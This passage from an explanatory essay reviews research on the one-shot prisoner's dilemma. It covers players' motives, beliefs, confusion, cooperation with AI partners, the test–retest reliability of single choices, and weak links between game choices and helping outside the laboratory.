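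A player might care about whoever earns less. Suppose she gives a weight of θ to the lower of the two earnings and 1 − θ to her own. In any prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs for both players, she always defects on a defector, and she cooperates with a cooperator if θ is at least (T − R)/(T − S). The threshold for guilt is the same, so her choices would match those of someone who feels guilt but no envy.

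Schneider and Shields found that players who would get a $4 reward cooperated less when their partner would get $6 instead of $4. Of these motives, only inequality aversion predicts that drop. A player who cares about the lower earnings would treat the two cases alike, because the lower amount is $4 in both, and one who cares about the pair's total would prefer the unequal reward.

Some motives for cooperating have little to do with how the money is divided. Gächter and colleagues mention enjoying the act of giving and following a moral rule. They also mention team reasoning, in which a player asks what the pair should do instead of what she should do, and magical thinking, in which she believes that her own cooperation makes her partner's more likely. Charness and colleagues add that people may learn to cooperate with those they meet repeatedly and carry the habit into the laboratory. Neither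 experiment tested these possible explanations against each other.

Even the motives that depend on money predict different behaviour in the $5 game:

| What the player cares about | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Only her own money | Defects | Defects |
| Her partner's money, at 60 cents per dollar | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Her partner's money, at 33 cents per dollar | Defects | Cooperates |
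| Equality, with guilt of 0.6 | Cooperates | Defects |

An experimenter who sees one choice, and doesn't know what the player expected, can rule out very few of these.

### Optimists cooperate more

If many people are conditional cooperators, those who expect more cooperation should cooperate more often, and at Santa Barbara they did. Across the four versions of the game, 69% of the 164 players who guessed that at least half of the others had cooperated did so themselves, compared with 17% of the 183 who guessed fewer than half.

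Charness and colleagues report a correlation of 0.98 between guesses and cooperation, but they calculated it from the averages of ten groups of players sorted by their guesses. Averaging removes most of the differences between individuals. Across individual players, the correlation is about 0.56. Gächter and colleagues found individual correlations of 0.48 among Nottingham students and 0.41 among online workers who played eight games, and 0.38 among workers who played once.

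The Santa Barbara guesses also suggest that many defectors could be pessimists. Of the 202 defectors, 151 guessed that fewer than half had cooperated, and only 12 guessed 70% or more. So if everyone had the preferences in the 71% example, most of them would still have defected. But the same guesses would fit selfish players who assume that others are selfish too.

People cooperate more when the gain from mutual cooperation is larger, but this seems to be only partly because they expect their partners to cooperate more. Gächter and colleagues estimated that this expectation accounts for 15% to 37% of the effect. Their estimate relies on strong assumptions, including that nothing else influences both what people expect and what they choose.

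### Do beliefs cause choices or justify them?

A player may choose first and then adopt a belief that fits the choice, instead of acting on a belief. Charness and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which Ariel Rubinstein and Yuval Salant found that people playing the game of chicken tended to state beliefs that justified their own choices. They also cite a 2014 paper in which Miguel Costa-Gomes, Steffen Huck and Georg Weizsäcker used a statistical method for separating cause from correlation and found that beliefs do affect choices.

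The 199 people at Santa Barbara who guessed without playing had no choice to justify. These were the average guesses:

| R | Actual cooperation | Cooperators' guess | Defectors' guess | All players' guess | Non-players' guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | 23% | 47% | 28% | 32% | 46% |
| $4 | 34% | 59% | 35% | 43% | 53% |
| $5 | 51% | 65% | 30% | 48% | 56% |
| $6 | 60% | 68% | 43% | 58% | 63% |

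Players guessed less cooperation than non-players in every version, by 14 percentage points at R = $3 and by 5 or 6 at R = $6. If players had formed their beliefs first and then acted on them, optimists would have cooperated and pessimists defected, but the average guess would have been about the same as that of non-players. The gap was largest where defection was most common, as one would expect if defectors lowered their guesses to excuse themselves.

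Another possible explanation is that facing the choice themselves may have helped players see how tempting defection was, since their guesses were closer to the truth than the non-players' in every version. The non-players also took part in separate sessions and may have differed from the players in other ways.

The option labels in the one-game study by Gächter and colleagues provide some evidence that beliefs affect choices. Most workers expected their partner to choose A, and cooperation was 31 points higher when A was the cooperative option. The labels were assigned at random, so the workers' preferences about cooperating cannot have caused the difference. But some workers may have been drawn to A themselves, so their expectations may not explain all 31 points.

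Charness and colleagues think that beliefs and choices affect each other, which seems the most reasonable reading of this evidence. If a researcher asks for beliefs after the choice, some of the people who say they expected the other player to defect will be making excuses.

### What second movers reveal

The second mover in the sequential game doesn't have this problem, because she already knows what her partner did. In the simultaneous game, the player with envy of 0.5 and guilt of 0.6 defects unless she is at least 71% confident that her partner will cooperate. As second mover, she always cooperates if her partner did, whereas a selfish player still defects.

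Schneider and Shields describe a 2007 experiment by T. K. Ahn and colleagues in which the same people played both the simultaneous and the sequential game. With each of three sets of payoffs, people cooperated more often as second mover, after their partner had cooperated, than in the simultaneous game. Some people who defect in the simultaneous game will therefore return cooperation. This fits the Verona results, where 78% of students playing for real money were conditional cooperators, while only about half of people cooperate in a typical simultaneous game.

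Schneider and Shields found another sign that uncertainty discourages cooperation. In the simultaneous game, raising a player's own reward from $4 to $6 did little to increase cooperation if the partner still got $4. When players moved second and their partner had already cooperated, they cooperated significantly more for $6 than for $4. Perhaps in the simultaneous game they expected a partner with the smaller reward to defect.

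A second mover who returns cooperation might dislike inequality or want to repay kindness. In the economist Matthew Rabin's 1993 model, people will give up money to be kind to someone who has been kind to them. A first mover who cooperates takes a risk that benefits the second mover, so either motive could lead the second mover to cooperate. An experiment could separate the two motives by letting a random draw make the first move on behalf of a real person. If the draw chose cooperation, defecting would create the same inequality, but the second mover would have no kindness to repay.

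### People who give exactly half

When players can choose how much to give, many choose amounts that neither altruism nor inequality aversion explains well. In *Heuristics guide the implementation of social preferences in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma experiments*, Capraro, Jordan and Rand (2014) gave each of 308 Mechanical Turk workers 10 cents and asked how much to transfer to a partner. The experimenters multiplied the transfer by 2, 3, 4, 5 or 10, depending on the group. Each worker chose once, and anyone who failed a comprehension question could not take part.

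An altruist in this game should give everything or nothing. Suppose she values each cent her partner receives at *w* cents, and gifts are multiplied by *k*. Each cent she gives then costs her one cent and is worth *wk* cents to her, so she should give everything when *w* is above 1/*k* and nothing when it is below. Someone who strongly dislikes inequality should instead match the amount she expects from her partner, because the two players earn the same only if they give the same. Since people's expectations vary, the gifts of those who dislike inequality should vary too.

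Fifty-two percent gave everything, 22% gave nothing, 19% gave exactly half and 6% gave some other amount. At higher multipliers, more people gave everything and fewer gave nothing, as altruism predicts, but the share who gave half did not change significantly. This last result is less certain because only about 12 people gave half at each multiplier.

Capraro and colleagues asked people to explain their choices. Among those who gave half, 24% said they wanted to be fair, 22% were unsure whether their partner would cooperate, 16% described a compromise between generosity and self-interest, and 15% expected their partner to give half. The rest gave no clear reason. The researchers suggest that many were using simple rules of thumb, such as "half is fair". Giving half produces equal earnings when one person divides a fixed sum. But if the multiplier is 3 and the partner gives nothing, someone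 who gives half earns 5 cents and the partner earns 25.

The stakes were tiny, so people had little reason to think hard, and they might use such rules less when more money is involved. Still, the result is a problem for the standard game, which forces people who would send half to choose between cooperating and defecting. A small change in the wording or payoffs might move them from one to the other.

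The workers then divided another 10 cents in a dictator game with a new partner. Gifts in the two games correlated at 0.56. Nearly everyone who gave in the dictator game had also given in the prisoner's dilemma, but many gave only in the prisoner's dilemma. Capraro and colleagues infer that the prisoner's dilemma involves the motives behind dictator gifts plus some others, such as hoping the partner will cooperate too. Some of the correlation may come from people wanting to be consistent, since they made the two choices one after the other.

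### Are cooperators confused?

Some cooperators may not realise that defecting would earn them more. In 2016, Maxwell Burton-Chellew, Claire El Mouden and Stuart West had people play a public goods game with computers, which cannot benefit from generosity. People still contributed, and they divided into the same types as when they played with humans, including conditional cooperators. Those who misunderstood the game contributed more. Matching a computer's contributions is fair to nobody, so people who do it may wrongly believe that it earns them the most.

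Contributions usually fall when people play a public goods game repeatedly. This may be because conditional cooperators become disappointed with free riders and stop contributing, or because confused players learn from experience that contributing loses money. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, tested these explanations by varying whether 616 participants in Switzerland saw others' contributions or their own earnings. Contributions fell more when people saw their own earnings, which supports the learning explanation. Burton-Chellew and West, in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, found that the declines in 237 published games also fitted this kind of learning.

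If this is right, confusion is a greater problem in a one-shot game, because players have no chance to learn from their mistakes.

Other researchers disagree that confusion explains much. In *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games* (Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher, 2023), telling people which strategy would earn them the most did not significantly change how much they contributed. If they had been contributing by mistake, this information should have reduced their contributions. People who contribute when playing with a computer may also understand the game but follow a social norm out of habit.

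A recent exchange shows how hard it is to measure understanding. Guangrong Wang, Jianbiao Li and colleagues repeated the computer experiment but let participants start only after they had passed a quiz. By their own measure, only 2.5% of participants in one study and 4% in the other then misunderstood the game. But Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, point out that 74% of participants in the second study still got the original comprehension question from 2016 wrong. Wang, Li and colleagues, in *Reply to Strømland et al*, answered that experimenters should minimise confusion instead of using it to explain cooperation, which is good advice for designing new experiments but doesn't help a reader interpret old ones.

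Asking people whether they understood the game is unlikely to show whether confusion explains their cooperation, because people who misunderstand a game often don't know it. In *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* (2024), only 2.8% of participants said they had not fully understood the task, and removing them did not change the results, but some of the remaining participants may also have misunderstood it.

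The prisoner's dilemma is easier to understand than a public goods game because a player has only two options and can see every outcome in one table. But the usual comprehension questions may miss an important mistake. A player might read all four cells of the Santa Barbara table correctly, notice that $5 each is better than $2 each, and conclude that cooperating will earn her more. She has overlooked that defecting earns her more whichever option her partner chooses ($7 instead of $5 if her partner cooperates, and $2 instead of $1 if her partner defects). Asking her which option would earn her more in each case would test for this mistake directly, but it might also make her focus on the temptation to defect.

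This mistake could also make confused players respond to the payoffs. Someone who compares only mutual cooperation with mutual defection will cooperate more as R rises and P falls, as many socially minded players do. The payoff results therefore show that people don't cooperate at random, but they don't show that people understand the game.

Exam scores provide some evidence that confusion is not the main reason people cooperate. If it were, students with higher scores should cooperate less, but at Santa Barbara they cooperated slightly more. Among students who expected the same level of cooperation from others, 100 extra points on the SAT went with about 2.7 percentage points more cooperation. High scorers also expected slightly less cooperation from others, which reduces the overall difference to between one and two points.

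### Machine partners as a test of motive

Replacing a human partner with a machine can help to separate motives, and the design determines which ones. If nobody receives the machine's earnings, a player has no reason to cooperate out of concern for another person's income. If the machine chooses on behalf of a real person who receives the money, that reason remains, but the player may expect something different from a machine or feel that she has no kindness to repay. Three comparisons of one-shot games found the following cooperation rates:

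| Participants | Who else could earn money | Human partner | Machine partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online, mostly British | The person ChatGPT chose for | 56% | 49% |
| United States | No one | 49% | 36% |
| Japan | No one | 41% | 42% |

The first row comes from *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025). Of the 3,552 participants, 2,905 played five games, including a prisoner's dilemma, and the other 647 tried to tell human decisions from ChatGPT's. About 1,900 of the players made one choice for when their partner decided and another for when ChatGPT decided for the partner. The partner would receive the money in both cases, so the seven-point drop can't come from caring less about whether the other side gets paid.

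Lower expectations may partly explain why players behaved differently with AI. They rated AI as slightly less trustworthy and cooperative than humans (2.08 versus 2.25 on a scale from 0 to 4). They were wrong about this game, in which ChatGPT always cooperated. But they also said they cared less about equality when AI made the decision, which suggests that their preferences changed too. Dvorak and colleagues say they cannot identify the exact cause. Making the two choices one after the other may also have drawn players' attention to the difference between humans and AI, just as comparing payoff tables seems to draw attention to the temptation to defect. When players did not know whether a human or ChatGPT was deciding, they behaved much as they did with humans.

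The other two rows come from *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025), which compares results from Japan in 2021 with American data from an earlier project, *Algorithm exploitation* (Deroy, 2021). About 200 people in each country played a prisoner's dilemma with either a human or an AI partner. The researchers told those with an AI partner that its developers wanted it to care about outcomes much as people do. The AI cooperated as often as human players in the same country had.

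Expectations don't fully explain why Americans cooperated less with the AI. Among those who predicted that their partner would cooperate, 71% cooperated with a human and 54% with the AI. In Japan the figures were 73% and 70%. A related trust game provides stronger evidence, because second movers already knew their partner had cooperated. In the United States, 75% of them returned a human's cooperation but only 34% returned the AI's. In Japan, 66% and 56% did.

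Guilt may explain the difference between Japan and the United States. After the games, participants who had defected on a cooperative AI rated their guilt from 0 to 6, and the average was 2.5 in Japan and 0.7 in the United States. Because they gave these ratings after choosing, the ratings may reflect how people in each country like to describe themselves.

The evidence for a national difference in the prisoner's dilemma itself is weak. The gap between human and AI partners was about 14 points larger in the United States than in Japan, but with roughly 100 people in each group, the standard error is about 10 points. Karpus and colleagues found a significant difference between the countries only in the trust game and when they combined the two games. They also collected their Japanese data before ChatGPT existed, and attitudes to AI may have changed since.

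Not every experiment has found less cooperation with machines. Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (*Exploiting the machine*, 2025) tested an artificial agent that played on behalf of a human in one-shot and repeated prisoner's dilemmas. People were as likely to cooperate with the agent as with another person in the one-shot games, but less likely in the repeated games, where they were more likely to defect while expecting it to cooperate. Anwar and Georgalos (*Playing Against the Machine*, 2026) found no such difference even in repeated games once players could chat with their partner. Chatting with GPT-5.2 before play raised cooperation with it from 49% to 84%. People also tended to cooperate with the chatbot whatever it did, but to copy a human partner's behaviour.

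In the American data, 49% of people cooperated with a human and 36% cooperated with an AI, nearly three quarters as many, although no other participant could gain from cooperation with the AI. Some of the people who cooperated with the AI may have misunderstood the game. Others may have acted out of habit, followed a moral rule, or treated the AI as though it could be wronged. The same motives probably also lead people to cooperate with humans, so concern for a stranger's income may explain much less of the cooperation rate than researchers usually assume.

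## Is one choice a reliable measure of a person?

To find the test–retest reliability of the prisoner's dilemma, researchers have to give it to the same people again and see whether the same ones cooperate.

### The same people over four years

In *Test–retest reliability of the SVO-Slider Measure and other psychometric measures of personality*, Frei, Wehrli and colleagues (2025) followed American workers on Mechanical Turk through six waves of paid games and questionnaires. The first wave, in November 2015, had 1,009 participants, and the last, in December 2019, had 397. Four of the waves included a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with T = 100 points, R = 60, P = 20 and S = 0.

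The workers also completed the Social Value Orientation slider, in which a person chooses six times how to divide points between herself and a stranger. Her average allocations are converted into an angle, which increases with the weight she gives to the stranger's earnings.

The table shows how closely people's scores on each measure correlated with their own later scores:

| Measure | After two years | After four years |
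|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, one choice | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Dictator game, one choice | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Slider, six choices | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| 14 questions about past helpful acts | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Five personality traits, two questions each | 0.76 to 0.87 | 0.74 to 0.84 |

The prisoner's dilemma was the least stable measure in the study, though the intervals for the personality traits were six months shorter. Longer personality questionnaires in other studies were also more stable, with four-year correlations of 0.64 to 0.74 for the same five traits.

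These figures combine random variation with real change in people over the years. A one-week correlation would help separate the two, since few people change much in a week. For the slider, it was 0.79. Frei and colleagues also ran the prisoner's dilemma twice in the first week, but they don't report a one-week correlation for it.

The closest substitute is *Behavioral Consistency within the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, by Haesevoets, Reinders Folmer and colleagues. They had 190 undergraduates play 16 one-shot prisoner's dilemmas for real money, each with a new partner and without learning any results. They also repeated one of the games in the same session, and choices in the two identical games correlated at only 0.45. If students and online workers are comparable in this respect, most of the inconsistency appears within an hour, and four years add little. So the disposition behind the choice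 may be fairly stable, even though one choice is a poor indicator of it.

The panel may slightly overstate how stable slider scores are, because people who took part in the last wave were about five years older on average than those who had dropped out, and older people's scores changed less.

### What a correlation of 0.33 looks like

If half of people cooperate on each of two occasions, a correlation of 0.33 between their choices means that about two thirds of people make the same choice both times, compared with the half expected by chance.

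Very different populations could produce this figure. In one, a sixth of people always cooperate, a sixth always defect, and the rest have a 50% chance of cooperating each time. In another, half the people cooperate 79% of the time and the other half 21% of the time. Having each person play twice can't distinguish these populations, yet "cooperator" would be an accurate label for some people in the first and for nobody in the second, where people only lean towards one choice.

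### Why the slider is steadier

The slider's main advantage is that it combines six responses. Individually, the six choices had two-year correlations between 0.26 and 0.57, averaging 0.46, almost the same as for the dictator game. *An accurate and efficient measure of welfare tradeoff ratios* points out that a score built from six responses almost certainly contains less noise than a single response.

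A single slider choice was still more stable than a choice in the prisoner's dilemma, probably for two reasons. The slider and the dictator game don't require a guess about what the other person will do, so a change in someone's expectations need not change her answer. They also allow graded answers, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma a slight change in willingness to cooperate can switch someone from cooperating to defecting. If this willingness follows a normal distribution and half of people cooperate, a correlation of 0.33 between their choices corresponds to about 0.5 between their underlying levels of willingness. The all-or-nothing format could therefore explain the whole difference in stability between the game and a single slider choice.

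The slider, however, measures only how much someone cares about a stranger's earnings, while her choice in the game also depends on whether she trusts the stranger enough to act on that concern.

### Choices that contradict each other

People who play several games with different payoffs often switch between cooperating and defecting. In the eight-game study by Gächter and colleagues, 25% of students always defected, 8% always cooperated and 67% switched at least once. Among online workers, the figures were 17%, 13% and 70%. Switching can be a sensible response to the payoffs, so the researchers also looked for switches in the wrong direction, such as cooperating when defecting on a cooperator pays 800 tokens but defecting when it pays only 600, with the other incentives unchanged.

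They compared four pairs of games for each of the three payoff indices. These are the shares of people who contradicted themselves at least once:

| Index that differed | Students | Online workers |
|---|---|---|
| TEMPT | 31% | 32% |
| RISK | 37% | 43% |
| EFF | 30% | 36% |

Someone who decided every game by coin toss would have a 68% chance of at least one contradiction on each index. The observed rates are much lower, but they include people who never switched and so could not contradict themselves. Among those who switched, the rates are about 45% to 61%, close to the rate for coin-tossing.

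Not every contradiction is a mistake, though. Cooperation tended to fall as the session went on, so a person who changed her mind halfway through could appear to contradict herself because of the order of the games. Some altruists also have a reason to cooperate more when RISK is higher, because lowering S makes cooperating riskier but also makes defecting more harmful to a partner who cooperates. In the games with T = 600 and P = 400, an altruist who expects cooperation should cooperate if she values a token for her partner at more than 0.31 of a token for herself when S is 180, and at more than 0.22 when S is 40. Someone who values it at 0.25 should cooperate only in the second game, which counts as a contradiction.

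### Do cooperative people cooperate in other games?

Alexander Peysakhovich, Martin Nowak and David Rand found that the same Mechanical Turk workers tended to cooperate in different games. In 2014, they proposed that people have a "cooperative phenotype", a general willingness to give something up to benefit others that persists across games and over time. Reigstad, Strømland and Tinghög (2017), in *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype*, looked for the same pattern among more than 7,000 people in Norway, Sweden, Austria and the United States.

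The correlations were mostly positive but often small. Gifts in the dictator game and contributions in the public goods game correlated at 0.22 in Norway, 0.31 in a new American sample, 0.12 in Sweden and 0.13 in Austria. Only the Norwegians played the prisoner's dilemma, and their choices in it correlated least with those in other games. The correlation was 0.13 with what they had contributed to a public good about four months earlier and 0.05 with their earlier dictator gifts. It was only 0.12 even with a second dictator game in the same survey as the prisoner's dilemma, so the four-month gap doesn't fully explain the low figures. In that second dictator game, the threat of punishment gave selfish people a reason to share. All these correlations are well below the 0.56 that Capraro and colleagues found between two games played back to back.

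The evidence for stability looks stronger when researchers compare groups. Reigstad and colleagues sorted Norwegians by their first-wave choices in the dictator and public goods games. Those who had given nothing in either game averaged about 30% cooperation four months later, compared with roughly 50% for those who had given part of their money and 60% for those who had given everything. Peysakhovich and colleagues found similar figures among Americans, except that those who had given nothing averaged 21%. Early choices predict later ones on average, but many individuals don't fit the pattern.

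Reigstad and colleagues also classify 71% of individuals as highly stable, meaning that their average choices in the two waves differed by less than about a third of the possible range. This standard is lenient, because 55% of people would meet it even if their two averages were unrelated and spread evenly over the range.

In all these comparisons, the payoffs changed along with the game. *Cooperation in public goods games predicts behaviour in incentive-matched binary dilemmas* (Mullett, McDonald and Brown, 2020) matched the financial consequences of cooperating and defecting across public goods games and two-option dilemmas, including a prisoner's dilemma. The 114 participants stated how they would respond to each possible level of contribution by others and made choices in the two-option games.

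People who contributed more in the public goods games were more likely to cooperate in the two-option games, but 28% of responses were clear reversals. For example, of the 60 people who had contributed at least as much in the public goods game as cooperating required, 47% defected in the matching prisoner's dilemma, even though they knew their partner had cooperated. Mullett and colleagues still conclude that people have a stable prosocial trait, partly because contributions predicted choices about equally well whether or not the two games had the same incentives. This is reasonable evidence of a general tendency, but the study had so few participants that it could have missed a moderate improvement in prediction when the incentives matched.

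People's choices seem to be less consistent across different types of game than across prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs. In the 16 prisoner's dilemmas that Haesevoets and colleagues ran, the average correlation between choices in two games was 0.36, and it tended to be lower when the payoffs differed more. In an earlier study by the same group, the average correlation between seven different types of game was 0.22, and some types were not significantly related.

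### How unreliability weakens correlations

Random variation in a measure hides its relationship with everything else. If two traits have a true correlation *r*, and researchers measure them with reliabilities *a* and *b*, the correlation they should expect to observe is

*r* × √(*a* × *b*).

Suppose the true correlation between cooperativeness and helping colleagues is 0.5. If the game has a reliability of 0.4 and the record of helping one of 0.6, the observed correlation will be about 0.24. A study would need about 30 people for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 at the usual significance level, but about 130 to detect one of 0.24. A small study that finds nothing may therefore have missed a substantial relationship.

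Researchers can also use the formula in reverse to estimate the true correlation between games. If each of the seven types of game had a reliability of 0.45, the average correlation of 0.22 between them would imply a true correlation of about 0.49. The games would then measure partly overlapping tendencies. This correction depends heavily on the assumed reliability, which few studies of the one-shot game have measured.

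In *Do multiple-trial games better reflect prosocial behavior than single-trial games?* (2020), Haesevoets, Van Hiel and colleagues had 178 students play eight one-shot prisoner's dilemmas and answer questions about donating, volunteering, protecting the environment and other helpful behaviour. A choice in one game correlated with the combined answers at 0.18 on average, and the total across all eight games at 0.28. The total had a reliability of 0.80, and the combined answers about the same. Removing the remaining noise from both would raise the correlation only to about 0.35, so unreliability explains part of the weak relationship but far from all of it.

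### Using several games instead of one

The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how much reliability improves when researchers combine several measurements. If one game has a reliability of *r*, the average of *k* parallel games has a reliability of

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

With *r* = 0.4 and five games, the reliability is 2/2.6, or about 0.77. In the example about helping colleagues, the expected correlation would rise from 0.24 to 0.34. Each extra game helps less than the one before, and ten games would raise the reliability only to 0.87. For the 16 games with an average correlation of 0.36, the formula gives 0.90, the reliability that Haesevoets and colleagues report.

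The formula assumes that the games measure the same thing equally well and that their errors are unrelated. The second assumption probably fails for games played in one session, because a bad mood, a gloomy view of the other participants or a wish to look consistent can affect every choice a person makes that day. These influences raise the correlations between games without reflecting a lasting trait. A rough calculation from the single-game correlations (0.45 within a session and 0.33 after two years) suggests that five-game averages taken two years apart would correlate at about 0.59, well below 0.77 but close to the slider's 0.64.

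Playing a series of games can also change the behaviour the researcher set out to measure, as the effect of temptation in the Nottingham studies showed. The average of five games therefore describes how someone handles a series of dilemmas, which may differ from how she would treat a stranger in a single game.

Spreading the games over several days would reduce the influence of mood and make the payoffs harder to compare, but it would cost more, and some people would not come back. In the panel run by Frei and colleagues, 19% of the first-wave participants did not return a week later, although the job required them to complete both surveys.

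### When one choice is enough

One choice is enough when a researcher wants to divide a large sample into two groups that differ on average, and a mistake about any one person does little harm. With several hundred people, for instance, a researcher can test whether cooperators volunteer more than defectors, though the observed difference will understate the true one. One choice is also enough when the choice itself is the subject of the study, as when an experimenter wants to know who cooperated under particular instructions.

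One choice is not adequate for judging individuals. In the population where half of people cooperate 79% of the time and the other half 21% of the time, a single choice would put 21% of people in the wrong half. Using the majority of five choices would reduce this to about 7%, if playing a series did not change how people behave. A manager who wanted to pick the ten most cooperative people out of a hundred could not do it with one game, because about fifty would tie for first place.

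## Does the choice predict helpful behaviour outside the laboratory?

In 2007, the economists Steven Levitt and John List argued that generosity in laboratory games may be a poor guide to generosity elsewhere. *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez, 2015) lists the six reasons they gave. Participants know that experimenters are studying them, and their choices are rarely completely anonymous. Context affects behaviour in ways experimenters cannot fully control. The stakes differ from those in ordinary life, and the people who volunteer differ from the people found there. The games also limit what players can do and how long they have to do it.

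These problems make it harder to predict who will be helpful, but only if they affect some people more than others, for example by making those who care about the experimenter's opinion cooperate.

### How well the criticisms hold up

Levitt and List's strongest point is that context matters, since renaming a game can change whether a third of people cooperate. The evidence on scrutiny is mixed. Larger stakes have mostly had weak effects on cooperation when different people played for different amounts.

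The choice of participants may matter less than critics feared. Frigau, Medda and Pelligra (2019), in *From the Field to the Lab*, had laboratory participants play dictator games that a representative sample of the population had already played. The two groups behaved broadly alike, with exceptions when giving was costly, and cooperating is always costly in a prisoner's dilemma. Reggiani and coauthors found no significant difference in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma, between people with a lot of laboratory experience and those with little.

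Players in most experiments also give away money they have just received for nothing. Harrison and El Mouden (2011), in *Exploring the Effects of Working for Endowments on Behaviour in Standard Economic Games*, had some people in Oxford earn their money first, by packing pipette tips into boxes or holding a squat. Earning the money made no difference to what people gave to charity in a dictator game with 90 participants. In a public goods game with 72 participants, the packing task reduced contributions only among the small subgroup who had never heard of game theory.

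In a critical reply to Levitt and List in 2011, the economist Colin Camerer argued that most experiments test general theories about how incentives and rules affect behaviour, so they don't have to resemble any particular outside setting. He wrote that most experimental economists agree that "realism, generalizability, or external validity are not especially important". Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez doubt this, because few of the experimenters they know would be content to study only how people play games.

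Camerer's argument works for an experimenter who wants to know whether a higher reward for mutual cooperation makes people cooperate more. There is also some evidence that such effects carry over to the field. Coppock and Green (2015) compared experiments run in both the laboratory and the field and found a rank correlation of 0.73 between the results, although they warn that researchers may have chosen and published the comparisons selectively. But this correlation is between treatment effects, so it doesn't show that people who cooperate in a game also help elsewhere. Showing that would require records of the same people in both places.

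### Five requests outside a laboratory

Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez collected such records and published the final version of their study as *On the external validity of social preference games* (2019). They recruited 363 people, mostly current and former University of London students, who came to a laboratory at the London School of Economics on three days of the same week.

On the first day, participants said how often they had done each of 20 helpful things, such as giving directions to a stranger or donating blood. On the second, they played seven one-shot games: two dictator games, two ultimatum games, two trust games and a public goods game. The researchers picked one game at random and paid everyone what they had earned in it. The public goods game most resembles a prisoner's dilemma. Four players each had £10, and the researchers doubled the total the players contributed and divided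 it equally among them, so contributing £1 cost a player 50p and earned the other three 50p each.

On the third day, participants did an unrelated task about consumer products and collected £30 in notes and coins, including enough small change to make a donation easy. They left the laboratory about three minutes apart. Outside, a research assistant made one of five requests:

| Request | People asked | Helped or gave | Correlation with public goods contribution |
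|---|---|---|---|
| Carry two light boxes to the basement | 50 | 88% | 0.14 |
| Lend a phone for a quick call | 44 | 70% | −0.04 |
| Give to a children's charity | 59 | 58% | −0.03 |
| Give to an environmental charity | 73 | 33% | 0.02 |
| Give to the laboratory's research fund | 48 | 50% | −0.08 |

Pairing the eight kinds of decision in the seven games with the five requests gives 40 correlations. Only one was statistically significant, a correlation of 0.54 between what first movers sent in the trust game and what they gave to the children's charity. Chance alone would produce about two significant results in 40 tests on average. According to LSE's *Learning about pro social behaviours out of the lab*, no correlation was significant after correction for the number of tests.

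The games were slightly better at predicting how helpful people said they had been in the past. The total score for these reports correlated at 0.20 with gifts in the dictator game and at 0.14 with contributions to the public good.

Each of the 40 tests had little statistical power. With 50 people, a true correlation of 0.14 would reach statistical significance only about one time in six. The request to carry boxes was a particularly poor test because only six people refused, which left almost no variation to predict. Combining the five requests gives a more precise estimate. Their average correlation with public goods contributions, weighted by the number of people asked, is almost exactly zero (95% confidence interval roughly −0.12 to 0.13). A strong link between contributions in that game and agreeing to these requests is therefore unlikely, though a weak one is still possible.

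### What other studies found

Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez also combined the results of earlier studies. *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field* (Wang and Navarro-Martinez, 2023) reports that 39.7% of the correlations between games and outside behaviour were statistically significant, and that the average correlation was 0.14. If half of people cooperate in a game and half help in some outside situation, a correlation of 0.14 means that 57% of cooperators help, compared with 43% of defectors.

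Far more than 5% of the correlations were significant, so chance alone cannot explain them, but selective publication might explain some. Researchers who find no link can easily conclude that the game was a bad match for the outside behaviour and leave the result unpublished. If they do find a link, they can usually think of an analogy that makes sense of it. The true average correlation is therefore probably below 0.14.

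None of this evidence comes from the prisoner's dilemma. The meta-analysis covered the dictator, ultimatum, trust and public goods games. The 2015 version of the paper lists 27 earlier studies, of which 14 used a public goods game, ten a trust game, six a dictator game and one a game about a common resource (four studies used two kinds). The University of Nottingham describes a study of American trainee truck drivers that used a version of the prisoner's dilemma, but that study concerns behaviour at work.

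The 14 studies with a public goods game are the most relevant. Six found the expected link between cooperation in the game and helpful behaviour outside the laboratory, six found no link for that game, and two had mixed results. A single prisoner's dilemma, which offers only two choices, would probably predict that behaviour no better.

### People who share a resource

Some of the most encouraging results come from people who depend on a resource that others can overuse. Ernst Fehr and Andreas Leibbrandt had 114 fishermen on a lake in north-eastern Brazil play a public goods game. Those who contributed more also used nets with larger holes, which Harrison and El Mouden explain presumably let more young fish escape and breed. In the Bale region of Ethiopia, Devesh Rustagi, Stefanie Engel and Michael Kosfeld compared 49 groups that managed forests. Groups with more conditional cooperators,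 as measured by a public goods game, managed their forests more successfully.

Shakti Lamba and Ruth Mace found that contributions in a public goods game among 413 Pahari Korwa villagers in central India did not predict how far the amount of salt each person took from a common supply departed from an equal share. In Sierra Leone, Maarten Voors and colleagues also found no link between 453 villagers' contributions in a public goods game and a measure of their contributions to a village project fund.

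The game may have predicted the size of the holes in fishermen's nets, but not how villagers divided salt, because net size reflects behaviour over a longer period. A fisherman uses the same net on many trips, whereas the villagers divided the salt only once. This explains the result from Sierra Leone less easily, because paying into a village fund is one of the closest everyday equivalents of a public goods game.

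The Ethiopian result is also about groups, not individuals. Random variation averages out within a group, so a game could identify well-run groups and still reveal little about any one member. Good forest management may also lead people to cooperate in the game, because members of well-run groups have learned to expect cooperation.

### Noisy measures

These links could be weak and inconsistent for at least three reasons. The easiest to test is unreliable measurement, which shrinks correlations. Suppose the true correlation is 0.4, one game has a reliability of 0.4 and one outside act has a reliability of 0.3. The expected correlation is then 0.4 × √(0.4 × 0.3), or 0.14, the same as the average in the meta-analysis. The 0.3 is a guess, because nobody knows how reliably people lend their phones, but the calculation shows that a moderate true correlation could produce a weak observed one.

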